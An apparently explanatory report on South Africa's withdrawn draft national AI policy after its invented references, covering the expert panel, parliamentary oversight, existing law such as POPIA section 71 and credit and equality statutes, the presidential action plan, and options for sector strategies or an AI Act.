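The two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT without disclosing it, differ from the reviewers, who failed to notice the result. But a question from Adil Nchabeleng, an uMkhonto weSizwe MP, makes the difference less clear. He saw nothing wrong in principle with using AI and asked what guidelines the department had for it. In ITWeb's account, Malatsi answered that staff must disclose their use of AI, but he did not point to any written rule in force when the officials used ChatGPT.

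If there was no such rule, the department would have to base its case against the two officials largely on a general duty to take care with official documents. The people who reviewed and approved the draft had the same duty, so the department would find it harder to explain why it had suspended only those two.

### A small panel or an open gathering

The MPs' other objections concerned the expert panel. They asked how Malatsi had selected its members, what it would cost, and why he preferred a handful of people to a colloquium, a larger meeting at which many interested groups could speak. (ITWeb put the number of members at six, perhaps leaving out the chair.)

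The objection about cost is the weakest, since the members are unpaid. On selection, Malatsi pointed to the members' mix of skills and called them globally recognised. That explains why the seven are qualified, but not why he chose them over equally qualified people. Malisa-van der Walt described them as "hand-picked". An open call for nominations would have let trade unions and civil society groups put names forward. It would also have taken several weeks, whereas Malatsi announced the panel on 12 May, sixteen days after the withdrawal. But the panel had still not met by 26 May, so a short call for nominations might have caused little delay.

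MPs had a recent precedent for a colloquium. Musgrave reported that one on developing and implementing the AI policy framework took place shortly before officials briefed the committee in February. It did not keep the false references out of the April draft, and could hardly have done so, since it was about the framework rather than the draft's reference list. A large meeting is a poor way to check a document line by line, but a much better way to find out that a proposal would hurt a group nobody in the department had thought about. A panel of seven, mostly academics and lawyers, is more likely to miss that kind of problem.

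The department could have used both, and Malatsi did not rule this out. He told MPs that the panel and the drafting team would still talk to people outside the department, with the panel helping to guide those discussions.

### Has the department consulted anyone else?

Consultation was on the committee's agenda from the start. In its notice of the May hearing, Parliament of South Africa (2026) said the committee wanted to hear how the department would develop a "credible and consultative" policy framework.

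According to Moonstone, Morwane assured MPs that wider engagement and public consultation would take place outside the panel before the revised draft returned for comment. The Citizen instead reported that broad public consultation would follow once Cabinet had cleared the draft. The two accounts are consistent if the department planned to meet selected groups first and hear from everyone else later.

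However, the timetable The Citizen printed had no stage for those earlier meetings. It began with the panel's orientation in June, continued through review, consolidation, drafting and a final reading by the panel, and ended with Cabinet at the end of the year. Officials could have fitted the promised meetings in along the way, but meetings without a set date are easy to drop when a project runs late.

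It is not clear whether the department has held any of the promised meetings. If it has, it could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of whom it met and what it changed as a result. If it has not, the best time has probably passed, because the drafting team's deadline was 30 November. Unless the team missed that deadline, any group the department meets now will be asking officials to reopen a finished text.

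MPs may also have expected a larger part in the process. The Citizen quoted Malatsi as telling them that an internal drafting team would ensure that "Parliament retains a prominent role" in finalising the policy. Mzekandaba, reporting the same remarks, wrote that the department would keep the prominent role. Mzekandaba's version is more likely to be right, because a team of the department's own officials would give a role to the department, not to Parliament. If so, Malatsi did not promise MPs a prominent role.

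### The November meeting

In November the officials redrafting the policy told the portfolio committee that they had no mandate to brief it on their work. TechCentral reported this on 24 November, as did Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act. Parliament does not appear to have published minutes of the meeting, a list of attendees, a date for a new briefing or a statement giving Sangoni-Diko's response.

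Having no mandate presumably means that neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani had authorised the officials to discuss the redraft. Civil servants without authorisation can do little but decline to answer, so the criticism belongs with whoever sent them. The refusal is easier to excuse if the committee had called them to discuss the proposed Act and then turned to the redraft than if it had asked for a briefing on the redraft itself.

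MPs could have learned whether the team would meet its deadline, whom it had consulted and how the panel's review had gone without seeing the text. The best defence of the refusal is that ministers normally keep a text confidential until their Cabinet colleagues have considered it, but that confidentiality protects only what the text proposes. The department had been more open with the first draft. In February, while that draft was still on its way to Cabinet, two deputy directors-general, Mlindi Mashologu and Alfred Mmoto, spoke to the same committee about the policy.

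The Constitution also supports the MPs' position. Section 92 requires ministers to give Parliament full and regular reports on matters under their control, and section 56 lets a committee of the National Assembly summon anyone to give evidence. Malatsi himself must therefore report, whatever his officials are authorised to say. If he does not offer a briefing, the committee can require one. It has few other ways to influence the redraft at this stage, because a national policy needs approval from Cabinet, not Parliament.

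Sangoni-Diko had argued for openness in July, at a symposium on AI governance held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus. According to *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026), she said the age when policymakers could "retreat behind closed doors" and expect their rules to last for decades had long passed. She wanted the state and the private sector to design the governance of AI together. She was talking about regulation in general, but her point applies to the redraft.

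In the same speech she called waiting for the perfect regulatory framework "a luxury that we do not have". More consultation is hard to reconcile with less delay, since holding meetings and acting on what people say in them both take time. The two aims conflict less if the meetings overlap with other work. For instance, the department could have met outside groups over the winter, while the panel was reviewing the April draft.

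### A text the public cannot read

The public will not see the redraft until Cabinet approves it for comment, as Whitehead reported in October. The main argument against this is that in April, Article One and News24 found the invented references within about two weeks of publication, after the department, the clusters and Cabinet had all let them through. Under the present plan, outsiders will again be unable to check the text until ministers have approved it.

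Errors are easier to fix before the redraft goes to Cabinet. If a reader reports a false reference by then, an official can remove it in a few minutes. If it is found only after publication, Cabinet will have approved a second faulty draft, and Malatsi may have to choose between defending it and withdrawing it. Weak proposals are also easier to change early. DLA Piper raised basic questions about who would pay for the proposed insurance superfund only about three weeks after publication. If the firm had been able to ask them earlier, the department could have answered them in the draft or dropped the idea.

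The department can reply that it is following the usual order. The first draft also was not made public until Cabinet approved it, and the comment period exists so that outsiders can find faults before the policy becomes final. If the department released an unfinished text, companies might start planning around proposals that ministers later rejected, and lobbyists could press for changes before the government had agreed its own position. This time, seven outside experts will also read the draft before it goes to Cabinet.

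These are fair reasons to keep the proposals closed for now, but they hardly apply to the reference list. A list of published sources reveals little about what the government intends and gives companies nothing to plan around. The department could publish the list a few weeks before the redraft goes to Cabinet and invite anyone to check it. Outsiders could then repeat the check that exposed the April error while a mistake was still easy to correct.

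Under the usual order, the public also had five weeks to comment on the 2024 framework before officials completed the April draft, but the redraft has had no public comment round of its own. The withdrawn April text gives readers some guide to what is coming, though it became less reliable in July, when the department moved towards letting individual sectors write their own strategies. The more the redraft differs from that text, the more of the comment period people will have to spend working out what has changed.

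## Which rules apply to AI while there is no policy

Companies and public bodies in South Africa kept using AI after Malatsi withdrew the draft. By May, they were adopting it rapidly although the country had no formal policy, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026). Malatsi had warned MPs about this "policy vacuum." In November, Olorunju (2026) argued in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* that the country's wait-and-see approach had left gaps that expose people to bias, deepfakes and data theft.

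South Africa has no national AI policy, but much of its existing law applies to AI because most laws cover what people and companies do, whatever tools they use. A bank that unfairly discriminates against a customer breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer program made the decision. Pansy Tlakula chairs the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law. At a webinar in May, summarised in Juta's *POPIA and AI*, she said that AI must comply with existing law, and that any AI-specific rules should add to data protection law rather than replace it. Lazanakis (2026), in *South African AI policy moves towards approval*, likewise expected regulators to judge AI under the accountability rules they already apply.

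A policy creates no legal duties, so someone treated unfairly by an AI system would have the same rights today even if Cabinet had adopted the April draft. The rules were to come after the policy. DLA Piper wrote that, under the original timetable, the government would have published requirements for high-risk uses of AI during 2026/27 and phased in the whole framework through 2027/28. The delay has therefore had little effect on people's legal protections so far, but it could have more from 2027 onwards.

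### Section 71, step by step

The Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) is the closest that South African law comes to regulating AI directly, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It governs how public and private bodies handle personal information, and organisations have had to comply with it since July 2021. Section 71 deals with decisions that a computer makes about a person. The text in Acts Online's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) comes down to five steps:

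1. The decision must have legal consequences for the person or affect them "to a substantial degree". Refusing someone a job probably qualifies, while recommending a pair of shoes probably does not.

2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing of personal information. If a human being played a real part in it, section 71 does not apply.

3. The processing must be meant to build a profile of the person. The Act mentions work performance, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences and conduct.

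4. If all of this is true, the organisation may not subject the person to the decision unless an exception applies. One exception covers decisions connected with making or carrying out a contract, provided that the person got what they asked for or the organisation took "appropriate measures" to protect their interests. The other covers decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies such measures.

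5. Where an organisation relies on appropriate measures under the contract exception, it must let the person make representations about the decision. It must also tell them enough about the system's underlying logic for them to do so.

The second step is the easiest to get around. Novazi (2025), of Stellenbosch University, warns in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* that a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends and then argue that the decision was not solely automated. European regulators have tried to prevent this under similar EU rules by requiring that the human reviewer have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.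 South African courts may consider these interpretations but don't have to follow them.

It is also unclear whether section 71 prohibits automated decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. If it is a prohibition, an organisation must make sure that an exception applies before it uses the system. If it is only a right to object, the organisation can use the system until someone complains, which people are unlikely to do if they don't know that a computer made the decision. Novazi thinks the wording can support either reading but prefers to read it as a prohibition. The text favours her view, since section 71 says that a person "may not be subject to" such a decision, although section 5 of the Act lists the protection among people's rights.

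POPIA does not expressly give people a right to an explanation of their own case. "Sufficient information about the underlying logic" could mean a general description of how the system works, or an account of what counted against a particular person. In a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU court held that the company had to explain the principles it had actually applied, and that disclosing a formula was not enough. A South African court could adopt that approach. But Novazi found no South African ruling even on what "to a substantial degree" means, so a company designing a system today must guess how strictly the courts will read the section.

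### Discrimination, faulty products and price-fixing

The Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act, usually called the Equality Act, forbids unfair discrimination by the state and by private companies. A person who believes an AI system discriminated against them can go to an equality court. They must first produce enough evidence to suggest discrimination, and the other side then has to show that it did not happen or was fair. This helps the applicant when only the company can see how its system works. But the applicant may struggle to produce the initial evidence, because one refusal seldom reveals a pattern.

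The National Credit Act is more specific about loans. Section 61 lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but they may not base them on statistics that sort people's risk by a ground such as race or sex (Acts Online, *National Credit Act, 2005*, 2005). A model that complies with this rule could still disadvantage one racial group by relying on home addresses, since many South African neighbourhoods remain divided by race. Section 61 also bans indirect discrimination, so a lender cannot defend such a model merely by showing that race was not one of its inputs.

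The Consumer Protection Act makes suppliers liable for certain harm from defective goods, even if they were not negligent, and its definition of goods includes software. A person injured by a faulty AI-controlled machine could therefore have a claim against its manufacturer or seller. The rule covers injury, property damage and any resulting losses, but not a purely financial loss such as the cost of not getting a loan.

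The Competition Act bans rival companies from agreeing to fix prices, even if they use software to carry out the agreement. The ban is harder to apply when each company's pricing program learns separately that all the companies earn more if prices stay high, because the companies may not have made an agreement or coordinated in any other way, as the ban requires.

People have stronger rights when a public body makes the decision. The Promotion of Administrative Justice Act requires decisions by the state to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, and lets people ask for written reasons if a decision has harmed their rights. A department that used AI to refuse a grant would have to give adequate reasons, not just cite the computer's output.

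### What regulators and courts have done

The Financial Sector Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial companies treat customers, and the Prudential Authority, which oversees their financial soundness, have published a joint report on AI without waiting for the policy. According to LEX Africa (2026), a network of law firms, the report urges companies to meet international standards for explaining AI decisions, have their boards oversee the use of data, and tell consumers when AI is involved in a decision. The report is not binding, and LEX Africa did not expect specific AI laws or regulations in 2026. The regulators can still act under their general rules if an AI model puts a bank's finances at risk or leads it to treat customers unfairly.

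For banks, a code of conduct under POPIA has more force. The Information Regulator (2022) issued one for members of the Banking Association and another for the Credit Bureau Association, and a breach of either counts as a breach of POPIA. According to Creamer Media's *Code of conduct of the Banking Association of South Africa* (2022), banks undertake to identify every process that uses automated decisions, check that each is lawful and put suitable safeguards in place. Banks therefore had binding commitments on automated decisions before the department had published even a discussion document on AI.

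Courts have also dealt with invented citations, the kind of error that brought down the April draft. In *Mavundla v MEC*, decided in January 2025, the High Court in Pietermaritzburg found that most of the cases a legal team had cited did not exist. In *Northbound Processing*, decided that June, lawyers in Johannesburg had relied on an AI research tool that invented cases, and they apologised. Both judges referred the lawyers to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines the profession. Neither needed an AI law to do this, because lawyers already had a duty to check the authorities they cite and not to mislead the court.

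### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan through its app. The bank's system scores her application and refuses it within seconds, without any employee looking at it. Existing law gives her several ways to respond:

| What she can ask for | From whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The main reason for the refusal, in writing | The bank | The answer can be brief, such as "low credit score" |
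| The name and contact details of the credit bureau | The bank | Only if the refusal was based on an adverse report from the bureau |
| Access to her personal information, and correction of errors | The bank and the credit bureau | Does not necessarily reveal how the system weighed it |
| A chance to respond, with information about the system's logic | The bank | Applies to solely automated decisions |
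| An investigation of a POPIA breach | The Information Regulator | The regulator does not decide who gets a loan |
| A ruling on unfair discrimination | An equality court, directly or through the National Credit Regulator | She needs some initial evidence |

Section 62 of the National Credit Act, as reproduced by Acts Online, requires a bank that refuses someone credit to state the "dominant reason" in writing if the applicant asks. This applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. An applicant who learns she was refused over a debt she has already repaid can have the record corrected and apply again.

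POPIA could give her more protection. If the bank had granted the loan, the contract exception would have applied without further safeguards, because she would have got what she asked for. Because the bank refused, it has to rely either on appropriate measures under that exception or on the banking code. Under the contract exception, she could ask how the system assesses applicants and explain, for instance, that her income varies because she does seasonal work. If the bank breached section 71, she could also sue for damages under section 99 without proving that it acted deliberately or negligently, though she would have to show that the breach caused her loss.

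If the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank could hurt its case by ignoring her request for reasons. Under section 61, a court may infer that a lender discriminated unfairly if it refused her credit, failed without reasonable cause to answer her request, and knew or could reasonably have known that she was a historically disadvantaged person. The court does not have to draw that inference.

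None of this entitles her to the loan. The National Credit Regulator's guide *Consumer Rights as per the National Credit Act (NCA)* says that consumers have a right to apply for credit but that a lender can turn them down. Under section 60 of the Act, as published on Acts Online, the lender needs reasonable commercial grounds for refusing that fit its usual way of managing risk. A refusal based on a model that predicts repayment well across thousands of customers could meet that test, even if the model is wrong about her.

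These Acts also do not clearly entitle her to have a person reconsider the application. Section 71 lets her make representations, but does not specify who must read them or what that person must do next. If an employee approved the refusal after a quick glance, the applicant might lose all her rights under section 71. No general rule requires the bank to have its model independently audited for bias before using it on customers. The withdrawn draft proposed duties on human oversight, explanations and audits, but as a policy it could not have bound the bank.

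### Silicon Valley and the action plan

While the department worked on the redraft, President Ramaphosa started a separate effort to promote AI. He arrived in California on 14 November, partly to inform the country's approach to the technology, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley* (2026). About 300 people from government, business and universities went with him. By 16 November, Patel (2026) had reported the 90-day deadline for the action plan in *'We must act fast'*.

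Mzekandaba set out the plan's four priorities after the delegation's return:

- Use AI to improve public services, starting with practical projects in areas such as health care, education and agriculture.
- Attract investment in data centres and computing, partly by building on the country's capacity for renewable energy.
- Develop South Africa's own AI capabilities and widen access to advanced technology.
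- Prepare for the risks, through stronger cybersecurity, regulatory safeguards and retraining for workers.

A small team led by the Presidency will draw on several departments and on experts from business and universities. Ramaphosa wants the team to have firm deadlines and the authority to coordinate work across government, and he has warned that it must not produce "reports without results". He intends to outline the programme in his State of the Nation Address in February 2027.

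The South African Government's *Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday, 25 November 2026* (2026) records that Cabinet discussed the visit, welcomed its strategic importance and noted the President's instruction. Cabinet did not approve a plan because none had been written yet. The statement requires the plan to settle which institutions are responsible for what, how the state will help fund start-ups, and what investment partnerships it will propose.

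Mzekandaba wrote that it was unclear how the plan would fit into the country's overarching AI policy, and the Cabinet statement does not mention the redraft when it discusses the plan. The plan and the policy do overlap. SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026) reports that Ramaphosa said in his weekly newsletter that the country must develop "legal and regulatory frameworks" that encourage innovation while protecting privacy and human rights. Developing such frameworks is also a large part of the policy's purpose.

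Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, made the relationship less clear. She told reporters in San Jose on 18 November that the 90 days were a benchmark for moving from discussion to implementation. But SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) reported that discussions were under way on whether the country needed guidelines or a policy framework. By then, Malatsi's department had been working towards a policy for more than two years. Ntshavheni may have been talking only about rules for the new projects. If she meant AI in general, she regards a basic question about the redraft as unsettled.

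Pilot projects in hospitals or schools can go ahead under existing law, so the plan doesn't need to wait for the policy. A bigger problem is that the two might divide responsibilities differently. If the Presidency's team gives certain institutions authority over AI in February and the redraft proposes a different arrangement in March, Cabinet will have to choose between them or send one back for changes. The team and the department could avoid this by agreeing on the division before they finish either document.

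### Has the missing policy caused harm?

The dangers Olorunju describes are real, but existing law covers at least part of each one. The Cybercrimes Act makes it a crime to steal personal data by hacking or to share intimate images of someone, real or simulated, without their consent. Using a deepfake to cheat people out of money is fraud. Equality laws cover unfair bias. South Africa's difficulty may be enforcement more than a shortage of rules, and Olorunju asks whether existing regulators and constitutional bodies have the capacity to oversee AI.

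A policy could help there even without creating legal duties. It could set out which uses of AI each regulator should examine first, commit money to training, and prevent two bodies from leaving the same problem to each other. The harm from the delay would then be the cases that a better prepared regulator would have caught, which is hard to measure. Automated decisions may also be causing harm even though no court has ruled on section 71, because people who never learn that a computer refused them have little reason to complain, and those who find out may not think a refused loan is worth a lawsuit.

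### Other African countries and investment

South Africa is late by the standards of its region. When the government published its April draft, DLA Piper noted that South Africa was about to join the few African countries with national AI policies, naming Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia. Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, about six years before South Africa's first discussion document, and Kenya launched a national strategy in March 2025. In July 2024 the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy that called on its members to act.

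These countries are ahead in planning, but not necessarily in legal protection. Kenya's rule on automated decisions, for example, comes from its Data Protection Act of 2019, which is more than five years older than its AI strategy. As in South Africa, people there rely on data protection law when a computer makes a decision about them.

The lack of a policy has not kept the AI industry out of South Africa. DLA Piper cites research for the African Union's strategy which found that South Africa had more organisations working on AI innovation than any other African country. Microsoft opened a data centre there in 2019, and the head of its South African business called it the country's first by a major cloud company, according to SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026). But South Africa has one of Africa's largest economies and a well-developed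 financial sector, which would attract technology companies with or without a policy. These examples show that companies will invest in the absence of a policy, but they don't show how much more companies might have invested if there had been one.

DLA Piper and TechCabal both discuss the delay, but neither names a company that held back because there was no policy. DLA Piper does mention other obstacles that would deter an investor, including limited computing capacity, expensive data, and problems with electricity and water supply. An investor planning a data centre needs a reliable power connection more than a national policy, though a policy might eventually help with these obstacles.

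Some investors were more worried about the policy itself. In April, ten days before the withdrawal, Masie (2026) attacked the draft in an open letter to Malatsi, *South Africa's AI moment is now*. According to TechCentral's summary, he warned that the country risked "regulating away" its part in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure. If he was right, adopting the April draft could have deterred more investment than the delay has. However, companies benefit from knowing which rules are coming, and those planning ten-year projects now have to wait longer to find out.

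## What form the rules should take: a national plan, sector strategies or an AI Act

There are three proposals for what form South Africa's AI rules should take. The draft that Malatsi withdrew in April was a national plan with new central bodies. In July, van Rooyen reported that the government would issue guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. In November, the portfolio committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. The proposals overlap, since the withdrawn draft also called for sector strategies and mentioned legislation as an option. They differ mainly in how much a central authority would decide and how much of the result a court could enforce.

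### The national plan in the withdrawn draft

The text of the draft, as the Government Gazette published it, has six pillars:

| Pillar | Examples of what the department proposed |
|---|---|
| Capacity and talent development | AI lessons from primary school to university, supercomputers, national data centres |
| AI for inclusive growth and job creation | Research centres, tax breaks and grants for start-ups, supervised trials of new products |
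| Responsible governance | Cybersecurity, data protection, a code of conduct for AI professionals |
| Ethical and inclusive AI | Risk levels, tests for bias, new oversight bodies |
| Cultural preservation and international integration | AI tools for indigenous languages, research links with other African countries |
| Human-centred deployment | Human control of critical decisions, explanations for the people affected, AI in public services |

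Each pillar has two or three "building blocks", 14 in all. *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027* reported that Alfred Mmoto, the deputy director-general in charge of policy, spoke of 14 pillars when he briefed MPs, probably because he was counting the building blocks. Much of the text is about skills, infrastructure and support for business. The rules for organisations that use AI are mostly under responsible governance, ethical AI and human-centred deployment.

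The rules would be stricter for systems that could do more harm. The department took this idea partly from the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and lists the uses that count as high-risk. The South African draft has four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, medium and low), but they appear together only in the schedule, and the department defined none of them. Its examples of high-risk systems, which are scattered through the text, include credit scoring, law enforcement, health care, and the control of water systems and energy grids. The law firm Webber Wentzel encouraged readers of its guide for businesses, *Draft national AI policy*, to send the department concrete definitions of high-risk uses in their own sectors.

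For high-risk systems, the department wanted organisations to:

- explain the system's output well enough for the people affected to understand and challenge it;
- tell people in plain language when an automated decision affects them;
- name an official or entity who is accountable for the system;
- test the system for bias and obtain independent certification from time to time;
- assess its effects on human rights and on men and women;
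- set the points at which a human being must step in.

Public bodies would have to meet a higher standard of openness than companies. A licence for high-risk systems appears only as an option.

The draft has no separate list of duties for medium-risk or low-risk systems and no list of unacceptable systems. The department wrote that it did not want to burden less risky applications unnecessarily, but it also called for mandatory gender and human rights assessments of "all AI systems". Taken literally, that would include low-risk systems such as email spam filters.

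### Who would have enforced the plan

The department wanted existing regulators to keep responsibility for their own areas. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA) would cover AI in telecommunications and broadcasting, and would make the companies it licenses assess the effects of their high-risk algorithms. The Information Regulator would cover personal data, the Competition Commission digital markets, and the financial regulators AI in finance. The department would coordinate a new forum of these regulators, the CSIR and the trade department. No health regulator appears among the forum's members, although the department treated health care as high-risk.

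On top of these regulators, the department proposed seven new bodies:

- a National AI Commission, or Office, to coordinate policy and monitor progress;
- an AI Ethics Board to enforce standards on bias, privacy and fairness;
- an AI Regulatory Authority to check compliance, audit systems and issue certificates;
- an AI Ombudsperson to hear challenges to automated decisions;
- an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI;
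- a National AI Safety Institute to study risks and write safety guidelines;
- a monitoring centre, itself run with AI, to track how efficiently the state delivers services.

The department did not clearly separate the jobs of the proposed bodies. The Regulatory Authority would issue certificates, but in another passage an "independent oversight body" would certify high-stakes systems. The Ethics Board and the Regulatory Authority would both enforce standards. In one section, the department called the Regulatory Authority a "Regulatory Council". The department also left open whether the commission and the board would be state entities or more independent non-profit companies, and suggested that the commission could house some of the other bodies.

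The superfund was meant for cases where, for instance, a hospital, a software developer and a data supplier all blame one another. The department modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, which gets its money from a fuel levy, but the draft names no equivalent source for AI. If the fund pays whenever responsibility is unclear, companies could have less reason to keep records that show who was responsible.

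The schedule divided the work by financial year:

1. In 2025/26, the department would finish the policy, publish draft requirements for unacceptable risks and start on national guidelines.

2. In 2026/27, it would publish the guidelines and put requirements for high-risk uses into effect. Draft requirements for medium and low risks, the sector strategies, and the design and funding of the new bodies would come in the same year.

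3. In 2027/28, it would carry out everything still outstanding.

The first of these years ended ten days before the draft appeared in the Gazette, so the plan was already behind schedule when it was published. Fasken's *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment* (2026) accordingly placed the process early in the second year. The order of the work was also awkward, because high-risk requirements were due in the year when the department would only begin designing the bodies meant to enforce them.

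Without an Act, the Regulatory Authority could not force a private company to open its systems to an audit, or fine it for refusing. A compulsory levy for the superfund would also need an Act. The national plan was therefore never a full alternative to legislation, because its most ambitious parts needed an Act to work.

### Guidelines from the centre, strategies from the sectors

Much of the sector approach was familiar, although the headline on van Rooyen's July report called it a "radical rethink". In the April draft, the department had already written that a national policy should set core principles and leave the detail to sectors such as energy, transport and manufacturing. In October 2025, Daily Maverick (2025) quoted Sondlo, a speaker describing the government's plans, as ruling out legislation with this policy. Each sector would instead choose from a set of ways to govern AI, and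 government bodies would coordinate between sectors. In February 2026, according to Lazanakis, the government still favoured several sector regulators over a single AI regulator.

This evidence suggests that the April proposal for an AI Regulatory Authority departed from the government's earlier approach, and that the July approach was closer to it. The department does not appear to have published a list of what it would drop from the draft. The Regulatory Authority is the most likely to be dropped, since it would have little to do if existing regulators oversaw their own sectors. A forum for regulators would still be useful, and an ombudsperson might be too, because someone harmed by an AI system may not know which regulator to approach.

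It is unclear which official announced the July approach or whether Cabinet has agreed to it. SAnews reported that in June Cabinet asked for national ethical standards. Common guidelines could serve as those standards, but only if every sector had to follow them.

The department also does not appear to have confirmed that the approach still guides the redraft. It probably does, since officials had described a similar one for months before the April draft. But the expert panel was free to recommend a different approach, and the drafting team had four more months to change it before its November deadline.

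The April draft lists some of the approaches a sector could choose. Principles-based regulation would set aims and let organisations decide how to meet them. "Guardrails" would set the limits within which an organisation can experiment. A "Just AI" approach would concentrate on reducing inequality. The department also thought some sectors might need legislation. Each sector's strategy was to have measurable targets, a budget and an institution responsible for each target.

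This approach lets people who know an industry write the rules for it. A banking supervisor is more likely than an agriculture official to know what harm a bad credit model can do. The approach works less well for systems that belong to no single sector, such as a general-purpose chatbot that people use for tax returns, medical questions and homework. If each sector regulates only its own use of the chatbot, nobody is clearly responsible for the underlying model. The department recognised part of this problem in April, when it wrote that the most capable models would need further policy and their own regulatory thresholds.

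### The committee's AI Act

An Act could cover such models directly. TechCentral and Whitehead both reported in November that MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act at the meeting where officials would not brief them on the redraft. It is not clear who proposed the Act or what it would contain, and Parliament does not appear to have published a bill.

Timcke, Schroeder and Haller had already written in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that officials meant the framework to lead eventually to a national policy or an AI Act. That is hard to reconcile with Sondlo's remark, unless he meant only that legislation would not accompany the policy.

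The April draft outlines one possible Act, which could regulate organisations at three levels: applications, such as a program that scores loan applicants; models, which many applications may use; and infrastructure, such as data centres. The department suggested starting with applications, because people's safety and rights are most affected there. This is sensible, because a court can find that a lender refused someone unfairly without deciding whether the underlying model was dangerous in general.

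The committee's own preferences are easier to infer from the speech its chairperson, Sangoni-Diko, gave at the Naspers and Prosus symposium in July. Mzekandaba reported it at length. Sangoni-Diko argued that good governance helps innovation because entrepreneurs, investors and the public need to trust the technology. She thought regulation should be "adaptive", changing as AI changes, and said no single model suited every country. She named South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's measures on generative AI as examples to learn from.

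She also said that only 33 of 178 countries had enacted AI legislation, most of them in the EU. If she was counting all 27 EU members, which share one AI Act, only six countries outside the EU had passed a law. South Africa would hardly be late if it took a few years to pass its own.

Sangoni-Diko's most specific criticism was of what she called the "reasoning governance gap". In her view, existing laws deal well with an AI system's inputs, such as the quality and privacy of data, and its outputs, such as labels, but poorly with how the system gets from data to a decision. Section 71 of POPIA can entitle people to information about a system's underlying logic, but only for certain automated decisions.

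The gap is real, but a law may struggle to close it directly. Even developers often cannot fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer, and an Act that required them to do so would either ban many useful systems or encourage developers to give plausible explanations that may not be true. Legislators could more easily require evidence about a system's behaviour: which data the developer used, how the system performed on different groups of people, and what happened when testers changed one fact about an applicant.

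She disagreed with the April draft on institutions, saying the committee believed the existing ones were "sufficient and just need to be better coordinated". She pointed to ICASA, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission, which were already dealing with AI products. She also described a forum of ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Film and Publication Board and the body that runs the .za internet domain.

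Opposing new regulators is compatible with supporting a new Act, because an Act can give existing regulators more duties and powers. If the committee still holds the view she set out in July, its Act would probably do that. But she gave that speech four months before the November meeting, and a committee can consider a proposal without supporting it.

An Act can also be adaptive if its drafters put the lasting duties in it and let a minister or regulator update the technical details through regulations. For example, the duty to test a system for bias could stay the same for decades while the approved tests changed every year. However, MPs would hand many of the important decisions to the executive, so they would need to limit what it could change and require public comment before any change.

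Prosus (2026), the technology group that co-hosted the symposium, was more cautious about legislation. It argued in an opinion piece that South Africa could learn before legislating, which the EU had not done. Prosus would have to comply with any new rules, so it has an interest in a slower start and in having implementers "in the room", as it requested. Its argument is still a fair warning against copying the EU's Act wholesale, but it is weaker against a short Act about harms that South Africans already understand, such as unfair lending.

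### An X-ray program in a public hospital

Suppose a public hospital uses a program that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The developer trained it mostly on European scans, and it misses the disease in a South African patient. Lazanakis wrote that the government raised this general problem in February, calling it imported bias, and wanted developers to train systems on representative local data.

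Existing law already covers part of the case. The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) licenses companies that make, import or distribute medical devices, and a program meant to diagnose disease counts as one. Distributing a device without the required licence can lead to a fine or up to ten years in prison. If the hospital was negligent, the patient can sue the province that runs it. The three proposals would add different things:

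| | National plan | Sector strategies | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the new rule | The department, with more detail in a health strategy | Health authorities, within national guidelines | Parliament, with details in regulations |
| Who enforces it | The AI Regulatory Authority, once an Act gives it powers | Health regulators, as far as their own Acts allow | The regulator that the Act names |
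| What a breach costs | No fine in the April draft; possibly a payment to the patient from the superfund | Nothing, unless it also breaks an existing law or licence condition | Whatever penalty Parliament sets |

Under the national plan, the hospital would tell the patient that a program had read the X-ray and name an official accountable for it. Someone would test the program for bias and certify it. But the department left SAHPRA out of its forum, so the developer might have to satisfy SAHPRA and the AI Regulatory Authority separately, with nobody responsible for resolving conflicts between them. The patient could complain to the ombudsperson, and might receive money from the superfund if it was unclear whether the developer, the hospital or a doctor was at fault.

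Under a sector strategy, people who understand tuberculosis would write the rule. They could ask for tests on scans from South African clinics, including scans of patients with HIV, whose tuberculosis often looks different on an X-ray. Provinces run most public hospitals, so they could refuse to buy a program that had not passed. A private hospital could ignore the strategy unless SAHPRA made the tests a condition of the developer's licence.

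An Act could require the tests in both public and private hospitals, and let a regulator order a hospital to stop using the program. The size of the fine is unknown. For comparison, the Information Regulator can impose fines of up to R10 million under POPIA, and in 2023 it fined the Department of Justice R5 million for failing to comply with an enforcement notice. For a public hospital, though, the order matters more than the fine, because the money would come from a budget meant for patients.

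### Comparing the proposals

Guidelines are the quickest to produce because they need neither new institutions nor a vote in Parliament. Sector strategies would be ready at different times, because financial regulators have already published a report on AI while some other sectors would be starting from nothing. In February, before it had to rewrite the policy, the department expected to complete the whole process in 2027/28, according to Mzekandaba.

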